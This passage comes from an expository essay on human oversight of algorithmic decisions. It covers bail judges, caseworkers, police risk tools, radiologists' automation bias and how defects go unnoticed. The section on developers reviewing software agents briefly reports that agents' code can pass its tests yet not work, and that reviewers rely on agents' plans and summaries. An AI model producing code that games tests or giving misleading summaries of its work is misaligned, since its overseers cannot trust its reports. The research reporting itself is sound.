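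Each teacher had a score predicting future performance and a short written evaluation from a personnel officer. The two always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Some participants learned that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others learned that consultants had.

In a February 2020 study of 605 members of the public, only 11.5% let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Most relied on the written evaluation, and there was no sign that participants gave extra weight to an algorithm's advice.

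A month later, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment and gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in some versions. The table shows how many of the 792 participants of Dutch descent let that teacher go.

| Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Both together | 8.6% | 12.3% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. When people who thought the score came from an algorithm and people who thought it came from consultants are combined, the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, though the researchers had predicted its direction. Nearly all of the difference comes from the consultant group. The experiment was too small to establish that the two groups differ, but it offers only weak evidence that people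 are selective about algorithms in particular.

The third experiment, in February 2021, involved 1,345 civil servants. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. The civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, and less likely to let the teacher go if the teacher had a Moroccan surname.

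Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this caution to the scandal, which a third of the participants mentioned when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. That is plausible, but participants may also have guessed the purpose of the experiment. We can't tell how long the caution lasts or whether it carries over to real cases.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust.

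Selective adherence is not necessarily a fault, since a good reviewer should be suspicious of an output that conflicts with something they know. It can raise or lower *p*, depending on whether the reviewer's prior belief rests on evidence about the case or on a stereotype about the person. Court records give some reason for concern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson (2018), who found that Kentucky judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants.

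### When the score hardly matters

A reviewer with plenty of other information may give the output so little weight that its errors do no harm. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Officers there read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained two models on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. This let the researchers vary the score without knowingly giving anyone advice from a worse model.

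When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing reviewers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on decisions.

I would put this less strongly, because only about 4% of these applicants got in.

 The margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

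Admission rates rose with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the rates would have risen with the score even if officers had never looked at it, because the models were trained to predict the university's own decisions from much of the same application material. The experiment also can't show whether the officers improved on the models, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. It does show that a human reviewer can keep some of the arbitrariness in a score from affecting the decision.

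### What an override costs the reviewer

The formula at the start leaves out what reviewers themselves risk by overriding. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it. A judge may hesitate to release someone the software rates as high-risk, and a doctor may fear the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure, even if they think the recommendation is wrong.

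In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found evidence of this among bail judges by comparing cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as a sign that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge might expect less blame for a release that the software had recommended.

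Reviewers may also have a limited number of overrides. A caseworker may have only a few housing places to give out, or a manager may tolerate only so many exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone with a fixed number of overrides should use them.

In the simplest case, a caseworker has one override and two decisions to make, one today and one tomorrow. Suppose that half the time the default is already best, and that otherwise an override gains ten points on average. Keeping the override for tomorrow is worth five points, so the caseworker should use it today only for a gain of at least five. An override worth three points would improve today's decision, but the caseworker should still save it for tomorrow. In the earlier formula, *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* now has to exceed the value of saving the override, not just zero.

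With more decisions and more overrides, the threshold changes with the time and the number of overrides left. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, doubling every gain doesn't change how often the caseworker should override, because it also doubles the value of waiting. The best rate depends instead on how the gains are spread. The caseworker should save overrides for rare cases if most would help a little and a few would prevent a disaster, but use them early if the gains are all fairly similar.

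One study compared its model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers were using their own judgement, so the researchers inferred a usual rule from past placements and counted any placement that broke it as an override. When the usual rule pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. A typical increase in the number of people leaving lowered the odds by 19%.

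This fits the model, but also the simpler idea that people are more generous when they have more to give. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, which could reflect early spending or a weekend backlog of cases. A more basic problem is that the caseworker in the model knows how much each override would gain, while most of the bail judges evidently did not.

The theory is still useful for interpreting override rates. A reviewer who rarely overrides may agree with the system or may be saving objections for serious cases, although very low rates can also be a sign of habit.

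### What the successful reviewers had

The best-supported explanation for useful overrides is that reviewers have private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. The hotline workers had the correct family history when the tool did not. The successful and unsuccessful bail judges overrode at similar rates and used the information that the algorithm also had in much the same way, but they differed in how they used the information it lacked.

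In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Court data showed that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The two groups did not differ in experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

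All these judges received the same kind of report, and they generally decided before the hearing. So giving reviewers extra information isn't enough if they can't tell which parts of it matter. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts, but did not test such training. Their estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise for a court to identify the best ones and give discretion only to them.

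Feedback might teach reviewers which of their hunches to trust, but the feedback they get is often skewed. A judge may hear about a new arrest after releasing someone, but never learns whether a person kept in detention could have been released safely. Similarly, a hotline worker who leaves a family alone and hears nothing more doesn't learn whether that decision was right.

Direct evidence that feedback helps is weak. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) in which ordinary people predicted reoffending with an algorithm's help. Telling them how accurate the algorithm was, or rewarding them for correct predictions, did not make them change their decisions significantly in response to its advice. However, this feedback was about the algorithm, and a reviewer who wants to improve *p* needs to know how their own overrides turned out.

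Incentives can make overriding easier or harder, and the formula suggests that how hard it should be depends on the direction of the override. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to decline a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. That is reasonable if missing a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, but it makes an inflated score harder to correct. Workers still declined about a third of the cases labelled mandatory.

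## How review becomes routine

Suppose a reviewer has 120 cases to clear in a 420-minute shift, which leaves three and a half minutes for each. A full check takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the file, compare it with the data behind the output and perhaps phone someone. The reviewer can fully check 35 cases if the other 85 get no time. If every other case gets a one-minute glance, the reviewer can fully check only 27. Fully checking all 120 would take 24 hours, or nearly three and a half shifts.

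Suppose that 12 of the 120 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who checks 35 cases at random will see three or four of the errors on average and approve the rest unseen, however careful the checks are. To catch more errors in the same time, the reviewer has to choose cases that are more likely to be wrong. If eight of the errors are among 35 self-employed applicants with irregular incomes, checking those 35 could catch all eight. The other four will still be approved, and so will similar errors tomorrow if the reviewer keeps checking the same type of case.

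### Saving effort for some cases

Lipsky described this kind of rationing long before officials had scores to review. Officials sort people into types and treat cases of the same type in much the same way. They save their time and energy for some cases and get through the rest quickly. Sometimes they pick the clients most likely to succeed, which Lipsky called creaming.

This account of reviewers' habits builds on the economist Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that administrators "satisfice", meaning that they look at the facts they can gather in the time available, then use intuition to make a decision that is good enough.

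A reviewer in a hurry can use risk scores to sort cases, reading the high-scoring files and passing the low-scoring ones with little scrutiny. This is sensible if the scores are right, but cases wrongly given low scores then get the least attention.

Reviewers don't always slide into confirming what the software proposes. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States about software that flags or scores children at risk. Nine combined the software's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and only one deferred to it. (Some practitioners counted in two groups.)

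The practitioner who deferred to the software was responding to a hypothetical case, in which a child had five risk flags but the practitioner's own meetings with the child had raised no concerns. The practitioner would have investigated immediately. Snow suggests that the practitioner may have been acting more from caution about a possible danger than from faith in the software. Nobody in the study said that a low score would lead them to drop a case that worried them.

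For some practitioners, the software interrupted a habit they already had. One American worker said that when the same families kept coming back, the team began to assume it could screen them out, and a score made the team stop and ask whether it was biased. A British practitioner said that long-serving social workers build up a high tolerance for neglect.

Snow's findings are weak evidence about what happens after years of use. Five of the 13 workers had not started using the software in their work, and the other eight had been using it for less than a year. They also had about an hour to discuss their work and three invented cases, unlike a worker who has reached the ninety-seventh case of a shift. One worker liked to predict a family's score before seeing it and was usually right, and someone with that record may gradually stop looking for the exceptions.

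### When agreement takes one click

Suppose a reviewer can accept an output with one click but has to write a reason before overriding it. If each reason takes six minutes, ten overrides take an hour, which is enough time for five full checks. A reviewer who is only fairly sure that an output is wrong can save six minutes by letting it stand. This makes reviewers more likely to accept the software's outputs, even if they don't particularly trust it.

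Most of the bail judges discussed earlier made decisions worse by overriding, so there is a good argument for requiring reviewers to explain their overrides. Having to do so might discourage them from acting on a hunch or a prejudice. But the requirement also discourages some well-founded overrides, which can take longer to write up than vague ones because the reviewer has to find and cite the evidence.

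Overriding a decision also leaves a reason that a supervisor can read and criticise, while accepting it leaves only a click, which looks the same whether the reviewer spent 12 minutes on the file or never opened it.

The British Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. Lawyers for people affected by it, quoted by the campaign group Privacy International, say that officials use IPIC in decisions about people in immigration detention and sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. The lawyers know this from their own clients' records, so their evidence doesn't show how often officials accept recommendations without explanation.

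The Home Office describes IPIC as a way to organise work. In a statement reproduced in a decision by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the department says the software applies rules to a pool of records and recommends which immigration action staff might consider next. The aim is for staff to spend less time searching for the next file and more time on casework.

A missing reason does little harm if accepting a recommendation only means opening a file and the official then examines the case from the beginning. It matters much more if the official treats the recommendation as half of the decision. Readers can't tell which happened from a record that gives no reason for the acceptance.

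### What a 95% agreement rate means

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is likely to be attacked again. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection the woman gets.

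Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), citing a 2014 study, reports that officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases. Officials still gave a figure of about 95% a decade after that study, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas also cites research finding that officers relied more on the automated level when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, as we would expect from the time budget.

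Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it, so the agreement rate includes any cases in which the officer thought the level was too high.

Raising a level also creates work for the police and draws on their scarce resources for protection. Police reassess a low-risk case every 60 days, a medium-risk case every 30 and a high-risk case within seven. When VioGén's developers set the cut-offs between levels for an earlier version, they aimed partly to match the number of cases in each level to the resources available for protection.

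An agreement rate alone gives only an upper limit on how many errors reviewers corrected. In 1,000 cases, 95% agreement means 50 overrides, so reviewers corrected at most 50 wrong outputs. They may have corrected every error if the system made 40, but they left at least 150 uncorrected if it made 200. Attentive reviewers of an accurate system can have the same agreement rate as inattentive reviewers of an inaccurate one, so judging the reviewers requires separate evidence of how often the system is wrong.

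The evidence on VioGén's accuracy is mixed. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. The New York Times also found that, in a judicial review of 98 women killed after VioGén had assessed them, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The risk levels do seem to distinguish between more and less dangerous cases, even though most of the killings were in cases at the two lowest levels. Those levels held about 87% of active cases in 2021, according to official figures that Eticas reproduces. The higher levels held the other 13% but accounted for 43 of the 98 killings, or 44%. This comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases cover different periods, and because women at higher levels get more protection, which may have prevented some deaths.

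These figures don't show whether officers should have raised more of the levels. To find out, someone would have to read the files of women who were harmed and look for facts that the officer knew at the time but the 35 indicators left out.

Poland's profiling of unemployed people is a useful comparison because many of the staff disliked the system. According to GISWatch, a civil society publication, frontline staff interviewed people at a computer, and each entry earned 0 to 8 points. The total determined which of three profiles the person got. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The system put 65% of people in the second profile, 33% in the third and 2% in the first.

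In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Yet HIIG reports that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. A low override rate in such an office may reflect the rules much more than the staff's opinion of the software.

An agency can learn more from the agreement rate if it also measures how long reviews take. Suppose reviewers agree with 99% of outputs, half of their reviews last under 20 seconds, and a full check takes 12 minutes. Reviewers must have skipped part of the check in at least half of the cases, whether or not the outputs were right.

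### Uncoordinated routines in Los Angeles

Reviewers usually depend on work that other people have done before the case reaches them. Pääkkönen argues in *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* (2021) that this dependence helps explain errors in an organisation. Errors arise both because the algorithm can't deal with unforeseen cases, which Alkhatib and Bernstein stressed, and because people carry out the routines around it in different ways without coordinating them.

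His main example is a system that Los Angeles introduced in 2011 to allocate housing to homeless people. He relies on Virginia Eubanks's investigation in *Automating Inequality* and on interviews that Karusala and colleagues conducted with caseworkers.

The process began with a survey in which a worker asked the applicant about matters such as recent emergency health care, drug use and violent behaviour. Each answer carried a fixed number of points. One algorithm added the points and sorted applicants into three groups. The lowest scorers got no housing help, the middle group qualified for temporary support and rent subsidies, and the highest scorers qualified for permanent housing. A second algorithm then matched the highest scorers with suitable vacant apartments.

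The same person could get a low score at one agency and a high score at another, because scores depended heavily on who conducted the survey and where. Some agencies held formal interviews, while others asked the questions in overnight shelters, where applicants already knew the staff and were more willing to talk about sensitive matters. Applicants had reason to be careful, because the system shared their data with 168 organisations, including the police.

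Staff then used the scores differently across the city. In some areas, a high score more or less meant that the applicant got an apartment. In others, staff took it as a sign that the person couldn't live independently, and refused them housing. Applicants could therefore qualify under the system's criteria and still be turned away.

Standardising the survey would have fixed only part of this. Even if every agency had asked the questions the same way, one office would still have treated a high score as a reason to house someone and another as a reason not to. A reviewer who checked only that the points were added correctly would have found nothing wrong in either office.

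Staff could not easily resolve this among themselves. The people who surveyed applicants knew them well but had trouble passing that knowledge on to the people who allocated housing. Some workers treated a person's score as the truth about their need, while others questioned it because they knew the person. They discussed difficult cases at case conferences, but Eubanks argues that making practice consistent across the city would probably take intervention from above and a lot of money.

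The case supports Pääkkönen's argument well, although better coordination would not have solved every problem in it. In some areas, high scorers got vouchers for renting privately, but many landlords didn't want homeless tenants, and agreement between offices about what a score meant would not have changed that. Pääkkönen uses the case as an illustration and says that a thorough test of the argument would require new studies of organisations.

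### What routines do well

Pääkkönen notes that researchers credit routines with making decisions more stable, efficient and accountable, so routines are not simply lapses in attention. The payroll check in HMRC's pilot was a useful routine because it removed some matches before anyone contacted the family.

Routines can also change. Feldman and Pentland, whose work Pääkkönen draws on, point out that a routine varies a little each time because particular people carry it out at particular times and places. Some of these variations become the new way of doing things. Berente and colleagues studied NASA's introduction of a new information system and found that such adjustments could absorb the problems it caused. Letting staff adapt their routines kept the organisation more stable than forcing every routine to match the software would have.

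Snow found a practitioner in children's services who knew the software's data were out of date and used it only to choose which children to discuss. The practitioner then told partner organisations which children had been chosen two weeks before the meeting, giving them time to collect current information. A colleague had repeatedly complained about the old data, felt ignored and stopped relying on the software.

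Adapting a routine to local conditions can make it harder to coordinate with others. Kremser and Schreyögg describe clusters of routines that fit together so well that the people doing one don't need to know how the others work. This makes complicated work efficient, but it limits how much information passes between groups. Established clusters are also hard to change.

How much variation an organisation should allow around an algorithm is an open question. Pääkkönen cites Charles Perrow's theory of technological accidents, which predicts that people should standardise their work when the technical steps are simple but closely connected and leave little room to intervene. Nobody seems to have settled whether this holds for automated decisions in public agencies. The Los Angeles case suggests that variation is acceptable in some parts of the work but not in others. Workers could build trust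 with applicants in their own ways without doing harm, but the same circumstances needed to produce the same answers because the algorithm ranked applicants against one another.

### How developers review software agents

Software developers now face limits on review time too. Many give tasks to agents, programs that plan and carry out work, such as writing code, with little supervision, and then have to check the results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they do this.

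Much of the checking happened before the agent started. Developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and agreed a plan with it or split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They reviewed the result afterwards, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in these reviews.

Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many relied on tests, because reading test results is much quicker than reading code. Earlier research cited in the study found that agents' code can pass its tests and still not work properly. Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers were similar, although two agents can make the same mistake.

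Disagreeing took more work than agreeing here too, though nobody had designed it that way. A developer could avoid a second review by accepting the agent's first version. Asking the agent to fix one problem meant reviewing everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is the rationing Lipsky described, but unlike most caseworkers, these developers could reduce later checking by changing the agent's instructions, writing better tests or giving it smaller tasks.

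The participants were heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, so we can't tell from the study how well these shortcuts work when an agent runs for hours and changes much more code. Even on a small task, someone who reads every line may not have fully checked the code. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

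## Why wrong outputs and defective systems go unnoticed

A reviewer who opens every file still has to decide which outputs look wrong enough to question. Psychologists study such judgements as detection tasks, like finding a tumour on a scan or a knife in a suitcase. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this approach to reviewers, who may be looking for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

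When a reviewer checks outputs, flagging a wrong one for a closer look is a hit, letting a wrong one through is a miss, and flagging a correct one is a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer then has 12 hits, 8 misses and 49 false alarms. Only 12 of the 61 flags, about one in five, are justified, even though the reviewer is 12 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a correct one.

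If this reviewer overrode every flagged output, they would correct 12 wrong decisions and overturn 49 correct ones, so a flag is useful only if a proper check follows. At 12 minutes per check, checking the 61 flagged outputs would take about 12 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 1,000 outputs.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold is how suspicious an output has to look before the reviewer flags it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for both. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs flagged and *F* the share of right ones flagged, then

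*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes about 0.25 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 1.9, where zero would mean guessing. The threshold, *c*, is about 0.7, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

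The table shows what happens if the same reviewer becomes more or less suspicious without getting any better at telling the outputs apart.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Justified flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8 | 12 | 15 | about 1 in 3 |
| As in the example | 12 | 8 | 49 | about 1 in 5 |
| Lower | 16 | 4 | 142 | about 1 in 10 |

Lowering the threshold catches four more errors but adds 97 checks, or about five hours of work for each extra error caught. The extra work is probably worth it if a wrong output stops someone's benefits, but probably not if it sends a letter to the wrong department.

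A manager who counted only the errors caught could misjudge reviewers, because one who flagged all 1,000 outputs would catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends testing people on true but surprising statements as well as false ones, and marking people down when they "correct" a true one.

### Rare errors

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. With 980 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, the odds are 49 to 1 that any particular output is right. Suppose the reviewer notices something odd in the file that is *r* times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. If a missed error costs *m* and a needless check costs *f*, flagging the output pays when

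*rm* > 49*f*

If missing an error were only as bad as making a needless check, the reviewer should flag an output only for a sign at least 49 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. If missing an error is 49 times as bad, any sign that points towards an error is enough.

When the system improves and only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, there are 499 right outputs for every wrong one, up from 49. If a reviewer kept flagging 5% of the right outputs, only about one in 43 of their flags would now be correct. Becoming less suspicious is therefore partly sensible, although it goes too far if a missed error does serious harm.

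People do seem to adjust in this direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare in laboratory picture searches can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40%. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. In such experiments, people's ability to tell targets from non-targets mostly stays the same, but they demand more evidence before reporting a target. They may also give up searching sooner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and that it has been hard to reduce.

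These experiments may not fully apply to office work. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks, including spotting road hazards and matching unfamiliar faces, in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Repeatedly hearing that there was nothing to find teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead counted more things as targets when real ones became rare. Many reviewers seldom learn how their decisions turned out, so the laboratory miss rates are a poor guide to theirs.

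### Watching a system that usually works

Errors are also harder to catch when a system has worked well for months. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, describes how designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch for failures. Bainbridge pointed out that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators' skills also fade when they no longer do the work, and they may be unable to check a calculation that is too fast or complicated to follow.

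Later research also pointed to complacency, which grows as people trust the system more. Researchers call these difficulties together the control problem. It affects experts as well as beginners, and training does little to remove it. People are most at risk when a system is usually right, and stay more alert when it fails often enough for them to expect failures.

A less reliable system isn't necessarily safer, though. Suppose that a poor system gets 100 outputs in 1,000 wrong and an alert reviewer misses 10% of them, so 10 errors get through. A better system gets only 20 wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and misses 40% of them, so 8 get through. The system makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 20%. If the system improves until it gets only 2 wrong, no more than 2 errors get through even if the reviewer never looks. The control problem therefore matters most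 for systems between these extremes, which are good enough to make people relax but still make too many mistakes to run unchecked.

### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the software gives no warning and the reviewer fails to notice a problem. In an error of commission, the software gives wrong advice and the reviewer follows it. Many experiments test only errors of commission. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of their answers, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

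The best-known medical experiment gave much higher figures. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly chosen by an AI system. This category was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

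| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but the study included only five very experienced ones, and even they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the percentages to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high. The fall in accuracy is also measured against cases with correct suggestions, which presumably helped, so it probably overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

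A newer experiment tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). They first read mammograms without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results published in July 2026. For cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But when the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, they correctly cleared the patient in 39% of cases, up from 21% without AI.

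The tool's failures to mark cancers did more harm than its false alarms. An experienced reader can examine a marked area and dismiss it, but nothing directs them to an unmarked cancer. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations when the tool missed a cancer, down from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. Readers may have looked at some of these cancers and decided that they were harmless because the tool hadn't marked them. This was a pilot study with 14 missed cancers, and everyone did the unaided reading first, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

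Less experienced readers of medical scans seem easier to mislead with a false alarm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. The figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

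Attention to marked areas is also how such tools help. An eye-tracking study announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) found that AI support made radiologists more accurate and let them focus more on suspicious areas. This focus becomes a disadvantage when the cancer is somewhere else.

### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

In these mammography and brain-scan experiments, people had to spot individual errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice that the system itself was failing. The experiment took place between October 2023 and May 2024, and the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026.

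Forty-eight participants in Germany each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. With each sound, they saw a graph of it and an AI recommendation. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

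The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first, they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they followed the bad advice about 42% of the time.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before giving their answer. The other half had to classify the sound themselves first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing. It is meant to get people to use the recommendation to test a judgement they have already formed, instead of starting from the recommendation.

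Judging before seeing the recommendation didn't help. In the final block, people who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, so the study is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But the unaided first answers of those who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment. Their final answers became worse because they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

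They also became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led physicians to question themselves before questioning it. This explanation is tentative, but it fits other evidence. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) found that warning non-experts that AI can be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias in a simulated medical task.

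After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants worked in a quiet room, without a patient or a medical history, on a system that went from good to useless within 40 recordings. A real fault might be subtler and harder to notice, or a physician might catch it from other information about the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may also have contributed. In the last block, the advice was wrong and the graph was mismatched, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

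Another arrangement would keep the AI's answer from the person altogether, so that it couldn't lead them to abandon a correct answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a method in which a person and an AI judge the case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the final answer is right 92.8% of the time. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the final answer is still right 80% of the time, the same as one person working alone. But the method needs a second person for each disagreement, and mistakes are often related in practice because some cases, such as a faint heart murmur, are hard for everyone.

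### Why a defect is harder to see than an error

The heart-sound system gave its wrong answers to the same person within a short time, whereas in most organisations the errors from a defect reach many people over many weeks.

Suppose that a defect affects 1 case in 200 and each of an office's 50 reviewers handles 40 cases a week. The office handles 2,000 cases a week, and about ten of them have the defect. Each reviewer gets an affected case about once every five weeks on average. Because these cases are spread unevenly, about 18 of the 50 reviewers won't get one at all in a given five-week period.

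Reviewers can miss the wrong outputs that the defect produces. A reviewer who flags 60% of wrong outputs will catch one caused by the defect about once in eight weeks. If 2% of all outputs are wrong and the reviewer also flags 5% of the right ones, only about one in 20 of their flags results from the defect. Each time, the reviewer can correct the case and reasonably take it for a one-off mistake.

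Now suppose that all ten weekly errors involve people with two employers, and that the office sees 20 such people a week, so half of the outputs for them are wrong. After ten weeks, an individual reviewer has handled 400 cases, including about four of these, two of them with wrong outputs. Few people would see a pattern in that. The office as a whole has handled 200 such cases, and the outputs were wrong in 100 of them, which is too many to attribute to chance.

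Someone still has to sort the records in a way that reveals the defect. If the office made 30 unrelated errors a week before the defect appeared, it now makes 40, which raises its overall error rate from 1.5% to 2%. A manager watching only that rate might attribute the rise to a bad week. If the records include the number of employers, the manager can compare people with two employers, whose error rate is 50%, to everyone else, whose rate is 1.5%.

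In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. A radiologist correcting one patient's report is an example of real-time oversight, while systemic oversight includes a system designer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions at scale.

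Pooling reviewers' corrections won't reveal an error that every reviewer misses for the same reason, because the pool contains only errors that somebody noticed. In the child benefit cases from Northern Ireland, for instance, the travel data had no return journey for any officer to find. To detect such errors, an organisation needs information from outside the review, such as complaints or later outcomes.

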